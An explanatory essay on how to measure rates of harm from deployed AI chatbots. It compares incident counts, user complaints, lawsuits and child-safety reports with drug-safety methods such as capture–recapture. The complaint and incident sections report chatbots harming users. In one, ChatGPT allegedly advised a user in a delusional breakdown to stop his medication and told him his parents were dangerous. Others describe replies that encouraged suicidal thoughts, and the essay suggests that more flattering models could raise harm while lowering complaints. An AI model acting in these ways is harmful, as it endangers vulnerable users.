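# Rates of harm per interaction for deployed AI models, and what to divide by

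## What a harm rate is and why a count of incidents is not enough

A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the number of opportunities for them over a stated period. Aviation authorities, for example, use accidents per million flights. AI companies and their regulators would like a similar figure for chatbots and other AI models, such as harms per million conversations, but they mostly receive individual reports, such as user complaints, press stories, and alerts from automated systems that scan for abuse.

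Suppose the number of reported incidents doubles in a year. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists the possible explanations: the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more of the failures, detection tools may be catching more of them, or deployment may have doubled while nothing else changed. A regulator would want to respond differently in each case, but it cannot tell from the count alone which case it faces.

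People still draw conclusions from incident counts. A report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the recent surge in AI incidents to wider deployment and use, then treats the surge as a sign that current approaches to preventing harm may be falling short. But if wider use explains the surge, each use may be as safe as before, or safer. One could defend the inference by arguing that more total harm is bad whatever the rate, but that claim needs different evidence from a claim that the systems are getting worse.

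### Counts, incidence and prevalence

The numerator of a harm rate is the number of harmful events counted in the period, which depends on what qualifies as a harmful event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explain that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, includes both alleged harms and near harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses, and notes that as of July 2025 there was no consensus definition of an AI "incident". Two organisations can therefore have different numerators for the same year even if neither has missed an event.

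The denominator is whatever the analyst divides by, such as messages, conversations, users or tasks. It stands in for exposure, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define as the opportunity for harm to occur. It can be a poor substitute, because most conversations with a chatbot are about recipes, homework or spreadsheets and offer no opportunity for a harm such as a dangerous reply to a suicidal person. The same problem arises in epidemiology, where HealthKnowledge's *Measures of disease frequency and disease burden* warns that including people who are not at risk makes the measured rate lower than the true one. In an invented example, 2,000 conversations in a million touch on self-harm, and the model replies badly in 20 of those. The rate is 20 per million conversations or 1 per 100 relevant ones, and both are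 correct. But if millions of programmers then join the service, the rate per million conversations will fall without any change in how the model responds to people in distress.

To make such choices explicit, Mengesha and colleagues have the analyst fill in a template before counting anything: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, shows why the period matters. Two cases of breast cancer per 100 women would be alarming in one week but almost certainly not over 20 years.

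Sometimes a bare count is enough. Six students at Oregon State caught meningococcal meningitis in the 2017–18 academic year. The expected number was zero, so nobody needed a rate to justify requiring vaccination for students aged 25 and under. A count could also be enough for a sufficiently grave AI failure that should never happen. Counts are not enough for comparisons between groups of different sizes. The chapter's example is 1,000 flu cases in the small town of Ashland, New Hampshire, against 100,000 in New York City. Two successive years of a fast-growing AI product differ in size much as two such towns do.

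Epidemiologists also separate incidence from prevalence, and AI companies' figures are easy to misread without the distinction. Incidence is the number of new events per unit of exposure over a stated time. Prevalence is the share of a population in which a condition is present, however long ago it began. The textbook gives the example of a class of 25 in which one student arrives at the start of the week already ill with flu and two more fall ill later that week. The incidence for the week is 2 in 24, because the student who was already ill could not become a new case. The prevalence over the same week is 3 in 25.

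Prevalence also rises when a condition lasts longer. After effective HIV treatment became common in 1996, the number of Americans living with the virus rose even though new infections held steady, because patients survived. A weekly figure for chatbot users in distress can rise in a similar way, since someone who is unwell for ten weeks and talks about it every week is counted in ten weekly figures. A rise could mean that more people are falling into crisis, or that the same people are staying in crisis or on the service for longer. A harm rate in the strict sense is an incidence, so it counts only new cases.

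### From a risky situation to a harmful outcome

Harm from a chatbot usually involves a risky situation, then misbehavior by the model, then a harmful outcome. A risky situation arises when, for example, a user in a suicidal crisis writes to the model or a fraudster asks it for help. The model misbehaves if its output or action breaks a stated rule, for instance by encouraging the suicidal user. A harmful outcome is an injury, a loss or other damage in the world. Each stage can occur without leading to the next. A model may handle the crisis well, and a bad reply may hurt nobody because the user ignores it. Someone can also come to harm after a reply that broke no rule.

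Makers of medical devices use a similar chain. Teaching slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) take it from the international standard ISO 14971. In this chain, a hazard (a potential source of harm) leads through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation. The chain separates a hazard from an injury, and an analyst has to estimate the steps between them.

Published AI rates mostly cover the early links. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which is more informative than most, estimates that about 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure how common risky situations are among the chatbot's users, and they would be above zero even if every reply were perfect.

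OpenAI reported that an updated model gave replies that fell short of its rules on self-harm and suicide an estimated 65% less often. This is a relative change, so nobody can work out how many bad replies remain without knowing the starting rate. A 65% cut could be a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. OpenAI did publish absolute scores on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, where 91% of the new model's replies complied with the rules, compared with 77% for its predecessor. But it chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warned that error rates on them do not represent ordinary use.

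OpenAI gave no rate for outcomes, such as how many of these users went on to hurt themselves. It probably couldn't have calculated one from its own logs, since the injuries happen after the conversation and somewhere else. So a statement like "harmful responses fell by 65%" describes only what the model wrote. Injuries may have fallen by 65%, by less, or not at all, depending on which harmful responses disappeared.

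### Reports as a product of three numbers

Between the harm and the report lies one more step, because somebody has to notice the event and send it in. The reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event reaches the body that counts it. With that, the number of reports comes apart into three factors:

reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

An example with invented numbers shows how badly the left-hand side can mislead.

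| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 3 billion | × 3 |
| Harms per million conversations | 1 | 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Harms that occur | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Share of harms reported | 1% | 4% | × 4 |
| Reports | 10 | 60 | × 6 |

Over the year, reports rise sixfold and the total number of harms rises by half, while harm per conversation halves. Someone with only the two report counts would overestimate the increase in total harm and wrongly conclude that conversations had become less safe.

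Dividing by conversations does not fix this. Reports rise from 10 per billion conversations in year one to 20 in year two, so the reported rate doubles although the true rate has halved. Even a company that knows its exact traffic needs to know the probability that a harm is reported, or at least have reason to think that probability has not changed. Reports can also fall while harm rises. If traffic stays at 1 billion conversations, harm doubles to 2 per million, and the share reported drops to 0.4% because the company has made its complaint form harder to find, reports fall from 10 to 8.

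Reports of incidents can follow actual events only loosely. Driverless cars are one of the few cases where someone has checked. California requires companies testing them to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those filings, month by month from 2019 to early 2025, with the driverless-car incidents that the AI Incident Database had collected from the press. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

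The formula simplifies by averaging the reporting probability over very different events. A death, for example, is more likely to reach a regulator than a small loss of money. The formula also assumes that every report describes one real event of the relevant kind, which is often untrue. One example is the CyberTipline, which the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs to collect reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Its reports with a link to generative AI rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, and HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* attributed the jump to growing misuse of AI. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* later showed that, of 1.5 million such reports in the full year, more than 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division, which had detected suspected abuse images in datasets for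 training AI models. About 182,000, roughly an eighth of the total, involved offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated material. That is still a large number, and may well be a large increase. But if the first half of the year had a similar mix, most of the jump came from one company searching its training data.

A new law can change the reporting probability just as sharply. In 2024 the United States began requiring online platforms to report the enticement and sex trafficking of children, as they already had to report abuse images. CyberTipline reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of trafficking by 323%, and NCMEC links both increases to the new requirement.

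OpenAI's own reports to the CyberTipline are harder to interpret. In a letter that US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's office posted online, OpenAI said it made 947 reports from January to June 2024. It counted 75,027 for the same months of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for 2026, without a usage figure. Mengesha and colleagues collected figures showing that ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to 300 million a year later. Usage therefore roughly doubled while reports rose 79-fold. The remaining factor of nearly 40 could reflect more abuse per user, better detection, new features that accept images, or more reports per case, since OpenAI may file several about one user or image. Nobody outside the company can tell from the published numbers how much each of these contributed.

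Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a true harm rate for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They estimated that users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The AI encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose by two thirds while their share fell from 60% to about 33%, much as in the invented example.

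The levels are not very reliable, because the study took its shares of bad replies from OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult conversations. The 60% figure is probably far too high for ordinary ones. The direction is more believable, though the study's simulation gave only a 59% chance that exposure was growing while harm per exposure fell. The study also counts bad replies as harm, but these are misbehaviour, and we don't know how many of those 4 million conversations ended in an injury.

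### Santoro's missing denominator

In an April 2026 essay, Santoro argues that AI governance counts harms without measuring the opportunities for harm. He makes an exception for driverless cars, because regulators can find out how many miles the cars drive. Deepfakes have no agreed unit of exposure. One could divide by the number of synthetic files people make, the number of people who see them, or the number of settings in which a fake could do damage. For hiring, he cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes, which is the number needed to calculate a rate of discrimination.

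He spends longest on healthcare, where hospitals already record adverse events and the data for the numerator are better than in other fields. He considers three possible denominators. The first is model outputs, meaning every prediction, risk score or warning flag, whether or not a clinician looks at it. This captures all the activity, but a single hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, and nobody can trace from current records which of them contributed to an injury. The second is AI-assisted decisions, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count these if their electronic records marked them, but most records do not. The third is patient encounters in which any AI system was active. These are the easiest to estimate from existing data but the least precise measure, since an encounter where AI did something trivial counts as much as one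 where it largely determined the diagnosis.

The same injuries would give a different rate under each denominator, and Santoro adds that each choice implies a different view of where responsibility lies. He does not explain how, but presumably a rate per output focuses attention on the model, while a rate per decision also includes the role of the clinician who accepted or overrode the output. He also wants any healthcare denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an acceptable average can hide a group of patients for whom the system does badly.

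Santoro goes too far in calling a numerator without a denominator "uninterpretable", as the six meningitis cases show. He also calls the denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. That seems right for hospitals and employers, which often have no record of when AI was involved, but less so for the large chatbot companies, which can count conversations from their own servers. Their main gaps are the probability that a harm gets reported and what happened to users afterwards. Even a hospital that logged every AI-assisted decision and every bad outcome would, as Santoro acknowledges, need a comparison with unassisted care to learn how many of those patients would have done badly without the AI.

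## What incident reports and complaints about AI capture

Public counts of AI harm depend on someone reporting the event, whether that is a journalist, an angry customer, a lawyer, or a company whose scanner has found an illegal image. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six stages. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it has to survive and reach a person willing to report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit that database's definition. The losses compound. If half of the harms at each stage got through, fewer than 2 in 100 would reach the database. At 80% per stage, about a quarter would.

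Some kinds of harm are also far more likely than others to be recorded. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user, if it spreads on social media, has a good chance of entering a database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down people from certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the system is replaced before anyone identifies the pattern. Because of this skew, multiplying every total by the same correction factor would not give the true number of harms.

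### News-based databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers who send in news articles and, less often, academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Editors then decide which of these describe a distinct incident. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, and 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions it had received. Most contributors seem to submit articles they come across, and only some search systematically. So an event usually enters the AIID because a news outlet reported it and one of a fairly small group of people happened to read about it.

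The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is more automated. A language model sorts groups of news articles about the same event into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant stories. The monitor held 9,218 incidents, over six times as many as the AIID, but some of the gap is duplication. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat a later article about an old event as a new incident. For example, a suicide that makes the news in March and leads to a lawsuit in August can become two entries. The monitor also lets through many "composite narratives", articles about a general pattern such as chatbots' tendency to give bad advice on self-harm.

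These quirks had a large effect when Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for cases where a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: entries about individual people | 2 | 6 |
| AIID: assessed harm count | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
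| OECD monitor: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |

Besides the six individual cases, the AIID entries for 2025 included three safety tests, in which testers got a chatbot to give a harmful reply, and three composite narratives. To produce the harm count, a language model estimated how many instances each entry contained. Two composites account for almost all of the increase to at least 10,014. One was an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was a review of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other harms. Harm therefore appears to have risen threefold between 2024 and 2025 if one counts only entries about individuals, sixfold if one counts all entries, and at least five-thousandfold if one counts every instance the entries summarise.

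Mengesha and colleagues treat the harm recorded in databases as a lower bound on true harm. This is reasonable for the individual cases but not for the larger figure, because OpenAI counted people in distress regardless of how the chatbot replied.

After the researchers removed duplicates and composites, a nearly tenfold rise in matches in the OECD monitor became a rise from one case to three. With numbers this small, a single extra news story would change the trend. Three cases is also far below the study's own estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in the United States in 2025. Part of that gap comes from how harm is defined, because a bad reply that leads to no injury rarely makes the news.

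People who read the same reports may count them differently. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of harm in ten AIID incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample is very small, but a regulator counting only "serious" incidents could have got noticeably different totals from these two reviewers.

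### Complaints from users

AI companies also hear from users directly, through thumbs-down buttons and report forms in the product. Pressing a button takes a second, so this channel probably picks up far more events than any regulator does. But it mostly records whether the user liked a reply, and a user may well like a reply that confirms a delusion. One annoyed person can also flag ten replies in the same conversation. And the button is of little use to relatives, who may be the first to see that something is wrong.

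Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* includes a complaint that a mother in Utah made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in March 2025. She said that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had been unable to find a contact number for OpenAI.

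Hers was one of only 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC received in about a year, at a time when the chatbot had around 700 million weekly users. Some of the others were about cancelling a subscription or falling for a fake ChatGPT website. One person's puppy fell ill after they followed ChatGPT's feeding instructions, and another person burned their skin after taking its advice on cleaning a washing machine. Six of the eight complaints Gizmodo printed describe delusions or serious distress. Three are fairly clearly about delusions: the Utah son, a Louisiana user who accused ChatGPT of inducing weeks of delusion, and a Virginia user in their sixties who had not slept for over 24 hours, convinced that someone was planning to assassinate them.

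A rough calculation shows how little of the harm complaints might capture. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and Mengesha and colleagues put the American share of ChatGPT's users at about 18%. With 700 million users, roughly 88,000 Americans would show possible signs in a week. If ChatGPT made things worse for one in a thousand of them, a fraction invented for illustration, there would be 88 cases that week, nearly as many as the complaints the FTC received about ChatGPT on all subjects in a year.

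FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers a wider set of about 200 complaints against AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, from Consumer Sentinel, a database that the FTC shares with law enforcement. Many are about usage limits or customer service that never answered, and some people had confused xAI with an unrelated crypto service. The database combines complaints sent directly to the FTC with data from outside contributors, so a person who complains in two places could appear twice. The FTC uses complaints to decide what to investigate rather than responding to each one, and a few vivid accounts may be enough for that purpose.

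Nobody has verified these accounts, and rejecting those with false claims could exclude real cases of harm. One complaint in Gizmodo's collection accuses OpenAI of stealing the user's "soulprint" and using it to update ChatGPT. An investigator might reasonably discard that as false, even though it would be the kind of case they were looking for if the user was unwell and the chatbot had encouraged the belief.

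### Lawsuits

Unlike a complaint, a lawsuit requires an injury grave enough to justify the cost, a victim or relative willing to make it public, and usually a saved conversation that connects the injury to the chatbot. Lawsuits therefore leave out nearly all minor harm and most cases in which the user deleted the chats. The cases that are filed can be unusually detailed. Mengesha and colleagues note that the suicides in the news often followed thousands of messages between the person and the chatbot.

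The number of lawsuits also depends on what lawyers think they can win. In May 2025, a judge let most of the claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot's effects on children, and rejected the idea that free speech law protects chatbot output. This gave other families more reason to sue, whether or not chatbots had become more dangerous. The case settled in January 2026, which left open whether the chatbot caused the harm. According to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*, the parties did not announce what, if anything, the companies would pay.

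Counting court filings and other reports can overstate or understate the number of people harmed. One death may lead to a lawsuit, several news stories and a complaint to the FTC, and so be counted more than once. A single filing can also cover an unknown number of people. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) covers suits by eight state attorneys general, who want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Nobody could work out from the number of suits how many children ChatGPT had harmed.

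### Reports that companies must file

US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it. Reports usually come from companies with automated scanners. NCMEC reported that in 2025 companies sent about 21.2 million reports and members of the public sent about 170,000. Only about 5,700 came directly from victims. Just over 300 of the more than 2,000 registered companies reported anything, and five of them accounted for over three quarters of the reports, so the national total can change when one of those five changes its scanner.

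OpenAI's reports of child sexual exploitation rose 79-fold between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes where such reports come from but doesn't explain the increase. ChatGPT accepts images, videos and files, and some users upload abuse images and ask for a detailed description, or use them in sexual role-play. If a chatbot can't yet accept images, the same person can't upload the same image, so no such report is made. OpenAI compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to find new ones. Any improvement in these tools will add reports even if users' behavior doesn't change.

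OpenAI reports requests as well as uploads, so the count measures people's attempts at misuse, including those the model refused. The count includes some people more than once because OpenAI sends follow-up reports in the worst cases and some banned users return with new accounts.

Amazon's increase, by contrast, came from its AI division's scans of training data, which produced the 1.1 million reports of 2025. In 2024 the whole company made 64,195 reports, including 30,759 from that division. Amazon told Bloomberg, in an article The Star published as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), that the scans looked for known images of real victims and that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had also deliberately set a low matching threshold, which it said "yields a high percentage of false positives", so an unknown number of the reports did not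 involve abuse images. Because the reports are unrelated to how people use Amazon's models, dividing the total by conversations would give a meaningless number.

A data scientist at Thorn told Bloomberg that many more companies had asked over the past year for help cleaning their datasets. If those companies report what they find, the count could rise further, even though cleaning datasets makes AI models safer.

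For months the public misread Amazon's reports, partly because the CyberTipline form had a single "Generative AI" box. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies tick it for newly generated images, for old images in training data, and for text requests that may have produced no image. In July 2025 The New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, though other accounts give 440,419, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. About 380,000 of the reports were Amazon's. A press release for a US Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated.

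NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later broke down the full year. The figures are rounded down and do not quite add up to the total of 1.5 million.

| What the report involved | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division, scanning training data | 1,100,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without a prompt | 145,000 |
| Some link to generative AI, but too little detail to say what | 133,000 |
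| Users uploading images and writing prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse images in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

After Amazon's explanation came out, Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. That seems too strong, because companies other than Amazon's AI division sent roughly 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, compared with 67,000 from all sources in 2024. But the breakdown doesn't establish a massive increase either. Only about 7,000 reports clearly involve people who made or held AI-generated images. The much larger category of files altered "without a prompt" could cover one-click editing apps as well as bare uploads to a chatbot, and NCMEC's description is too short to tell.

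NCMEC found that fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted to the CyberTipline in 2025 were unique, and that only 28% of the videos were. Pictures of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Whether including repeats is double counting depends on what the count is meant to measure. Each new upload may be a separate offence and may harm the person in the picture again, but it does not mean that someone has abused another child.

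A sudden rise can also make a count more accurate. With the 2024 reporting law, online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC regards the new figure as more realistic. On that view, the earlier numbers were low mainly because few companies were reporting it.

### Why people who are harmed may not complain

Company scanners can find illegal images automatically, but most other chatbot harms are detected only if a person notices them, and the harm itself can prevent that. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* opens with a man called David, who offers to look at his friend Michael's programming project and finds that none of the code makes sense. Michael had asked for a second opinion on the code, not for help with his state of mind. Someone who believes a chatbot has helped them make a discovery has no reason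 to file a complaint about it.

Users sometimes recognise harm only later. A Florida user told the FTC about a long relationship with ChatGPT that had felt like therapy and spiritual guidance. They became distressed when they realised that the experience "had been generated synthetically". Before then, they might have rated the chatbot highly. Late recognition also means that a complaint made in June may be about harm that began months earlier.

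Other people know that something went wrong but would rather not discuss it. Reporting a bad reply about suicide or sex can mean showing a stranger the whole conversation. One parent told the FTC that, after their son's funeral, ChatGPT had admitted to making a joke about sexually assaulting a child. The parent was so shocked that they immediately deleted the app and all their conversations. They had kept screenshots and did complain, but someone who deletes everything and wants to forget it leaves no evidence.

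It can also be hard to tell whether the chatbot was to blame. The burned skin and the sick puppy were easy cases, because the person followed one instruction and the harm came soon afterwards. A patient who gives up a treatment after months of conversations, and then gets worse, may blame the illness, the doctor or themselves. Complaints will therefore overrepresent quick physical injuries relative to slower harms. Some victims never used the model, such as people who lose money to a scam. They usually can't tell whether AI wrote the messages, and the scammer will not report it. Drug regulators face many of the same problems, but researchers have at least measured how many cases of harm from medicines go unreported.

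The chance of a complaint may also depend on the model's manner. FedScoop quotes a user who shook uncontrollably and could not eat after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that some users found warmer than its successor. Their psychiatrist had seen them improving with the model's help and had to adjust their medication when it disappeared. The harm may well be real, but the user was complaining about losing the chatbot. People who are too attached to such a model may have little wish to complain while it is still available, so if a company made its chatbot more flattering, complaints could fall while harm rose.

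## How drug-safety systems work with incomplete reports

Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal a drug's rare side effects, and much of the evidence for them comes from people who take the drug after it goes on sale. Regulators ask doctors, patients and companies to report suspected harms, a method known as spontaneous reporting. They have worked with these incomplete reports since the 1960s, when the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark started the first national systems, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. The World Health Organization set up an international programme after the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects.

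### From a suspected reaction to a database

Suppose a woman develops a severe rash a week after starting a new medicine. The regulator won't learn of it unless she or her doctor suspects the medicine. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* explains that in the United States either of them can then report the rash to the agency or to the manufacturer, but neither has to. The manufacturer normally must pass on any report it receives. If the reaction is serious and the product's label does not mention it, the manufacturer must send an "expedited" report within 15 days.

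Staff code the reaction in a standard medical vocabulary, so that analysts can count differently worded descriptions of the same problem together. The report then enters a database. American drug reports long went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In March 2026 FDA launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which also takes in reports on vaccines, cosmetics and other products. The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases. Britain's equivalent for medicines is the Yellow Card scheme, and national agencies around the world forward their reports to VigiBase, the WHO's global database.

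A single report can list five drugs and three reactions without linking any drug to any reaction. Widely used drugs appear in many reports because many people take them. Some events appear twice, and nobody has to show that the drug caused the problem. For these reasons, FDA warns that the information "cannot be used to estimate the incidence (occurrence rates) of the events reported". Visitors to the AEMS dashboard have to acknowledge a broader warning before they see any data. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* quotes the warning that the reports alone cannot establish event rates, show how rates change over time, or compare rates between products, all of which people try to do with AI incident counts.

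Regulators keep collecting the reports because they are useful for detecting signals, meaning possible new risks that should be investigated. A handful of reports of unusual reactions to one drug can be enough for a signal, even if most cases are never reported.

### How many reactions go unreported

Researchers measure underreporting by searching intensively for drug reactions in a group of patients, for instance by reading hospital records, and then checking how many of those reactions were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported.

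That figure varies between studies, though people often quote it as a constant. In the middle half of the studies, the share of reactions that went unreported ranged from 82% to 98%. Across that range, 100 reports could stand for anywhere from about 560 reactions to 5,000. A quarter of the studies lay above the range and another quarter below it.

Studies found that most serious reactions went unreported too. In general practice, there was some evidence that doctors reported serious reactions more reliably than mild ones. In the studies that allowed a comparison, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

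Other estimates vary even more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme. At a single Australian centre, reports had been filed for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Severity alone therefore doesn't determine whether a reaction is reported. Local habits may matter more. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found a strong link between underreporting and health professionals' knowledge of and attitudes towards reporting.

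Reporting can also be nearly complete. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the US aviation authority receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. These collisions are hard to mistake for anything else, and pilots, airports and air traffic controllers can all report them. Most harm from chatbots is more like a drug reaction, because someone has to suspect the product before reporting it.

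An AI company that multiplied its complaints by 17 based on the 94% figure would have no reason to trust the result, because the figure is an average over medicines, countries and decades. AI companies could instead borrow the method of searching a small area thoroughly and checking how many of the harms found there led to a report.

### Estimating the total from two lists

An intensive search will miss some cases too. Capture–recapture estimates how many cases are missing from both the search and the reports. Ecologists invented it to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the population.

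Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, applied this to kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French university hospital in the first half of 2019. By going through patients' records they found 445 cases. The national drug-safety database contained 36 cases from the same hospital and period, and 27 of these were also among the 445. So the record search had found 27 of the 36 reported cases, or 75%. If it found the same share of all cases, then 445 is 75% of the total, and the total is about 593. The general formula is

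total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) ÷ cases on both lists

or 445 × 36 ÷ 27. Since the two lists together contain 454 different cases, about 139 were on neither. The database had received only 6.1% of the estimated total, although French law obliges health professionals to report.

The formula works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not make a case more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose there are 1,000 real cases, and one list catches 200 of them and the other 100. If the lists are independent, they should share about 20 cases, and the formula gives the right answer, 1,000. But if both lists mostly catch the most dramatic cases, they might share 50, and the estimate drops to 400. If the lists tend to catch different cases, they might share only 10, and the estimate rises to 2,000.

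Testing for this requires a third list. Among the cases on it, researchers can check whether those on the first list are unusually likely to appear on the second. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* did so with breast cancer cases from a tissue-sample registry, doctors' team meetings and a screening programme. Pairing the meetings with the screening programme gave an estimated total of 958, while the other two pairs gave 814 and 766. Checking the meetings and screening lists against the registry showed that the odds of being on one were about half as high for patients on the other. The researchers then merged these two lists and compared the result with the registry, which gave a total of about 803.

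Rey and colleagues had only two lists, which they argue were independent because the hospital department behind the record search does not usually send in drug reports. But the lists could still be dependent through severity. Of the reported cases, 53% were in the most severe grade, compared with 18% of the unreported ones. If severe cases were also easier to find in the records, the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the true total is above 593. The researchers also made separate estimates for injuries that began inside and outside the hospital. This is a sensible way to reduce such problems, but it leaves very few matches. The estimate of 364 for injuries that began in the hospital rests on 8 shared cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 235 to 494, and the lower end is below the 268 cases the researchers had already found.

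An AI company could try this by matching users' complaints about, say, delusional conversations with the conversations its own software flags. The overlap would probably be too large, since conversations with explicit and alarming language are more likely both to prompt a complaint and to be flagged, so the result would be more useful as a minimum than as an estimate. It would also leave out any kind of harm that neither users nor the software notice.

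*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) estimates underreporting without matching individual cases. For two kinds of eye drops, it compares spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that an active study found per 10,000 daily doses used. The gap between the two rates indicates how much goes unreported. This method might suit AI companies better than matching cases, because they could use it without linking a complaint to a named person's conversations. It requires the people in the active study to resemble ordinary users.

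### Publicity and the age of a drug

Even a good estimate of underreporting can go out of date quickly. FDA training slides on interpreting the reports list media attention first among the factors that affect reporting. The RotaShield vaccine is an example of how large that effect can be.

RotaShield protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea, and went on sale in the United States in 1998. Doctors began to report cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. By early July 1999, 15 reports had reached the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On July 16, CDC recommended that doctors temporarily stop using the vaccine. By the end of December, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*,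 there were 112 reports, all about infants who had fallen ill before mid-August. Most of the increase came after CDC's recommendation.

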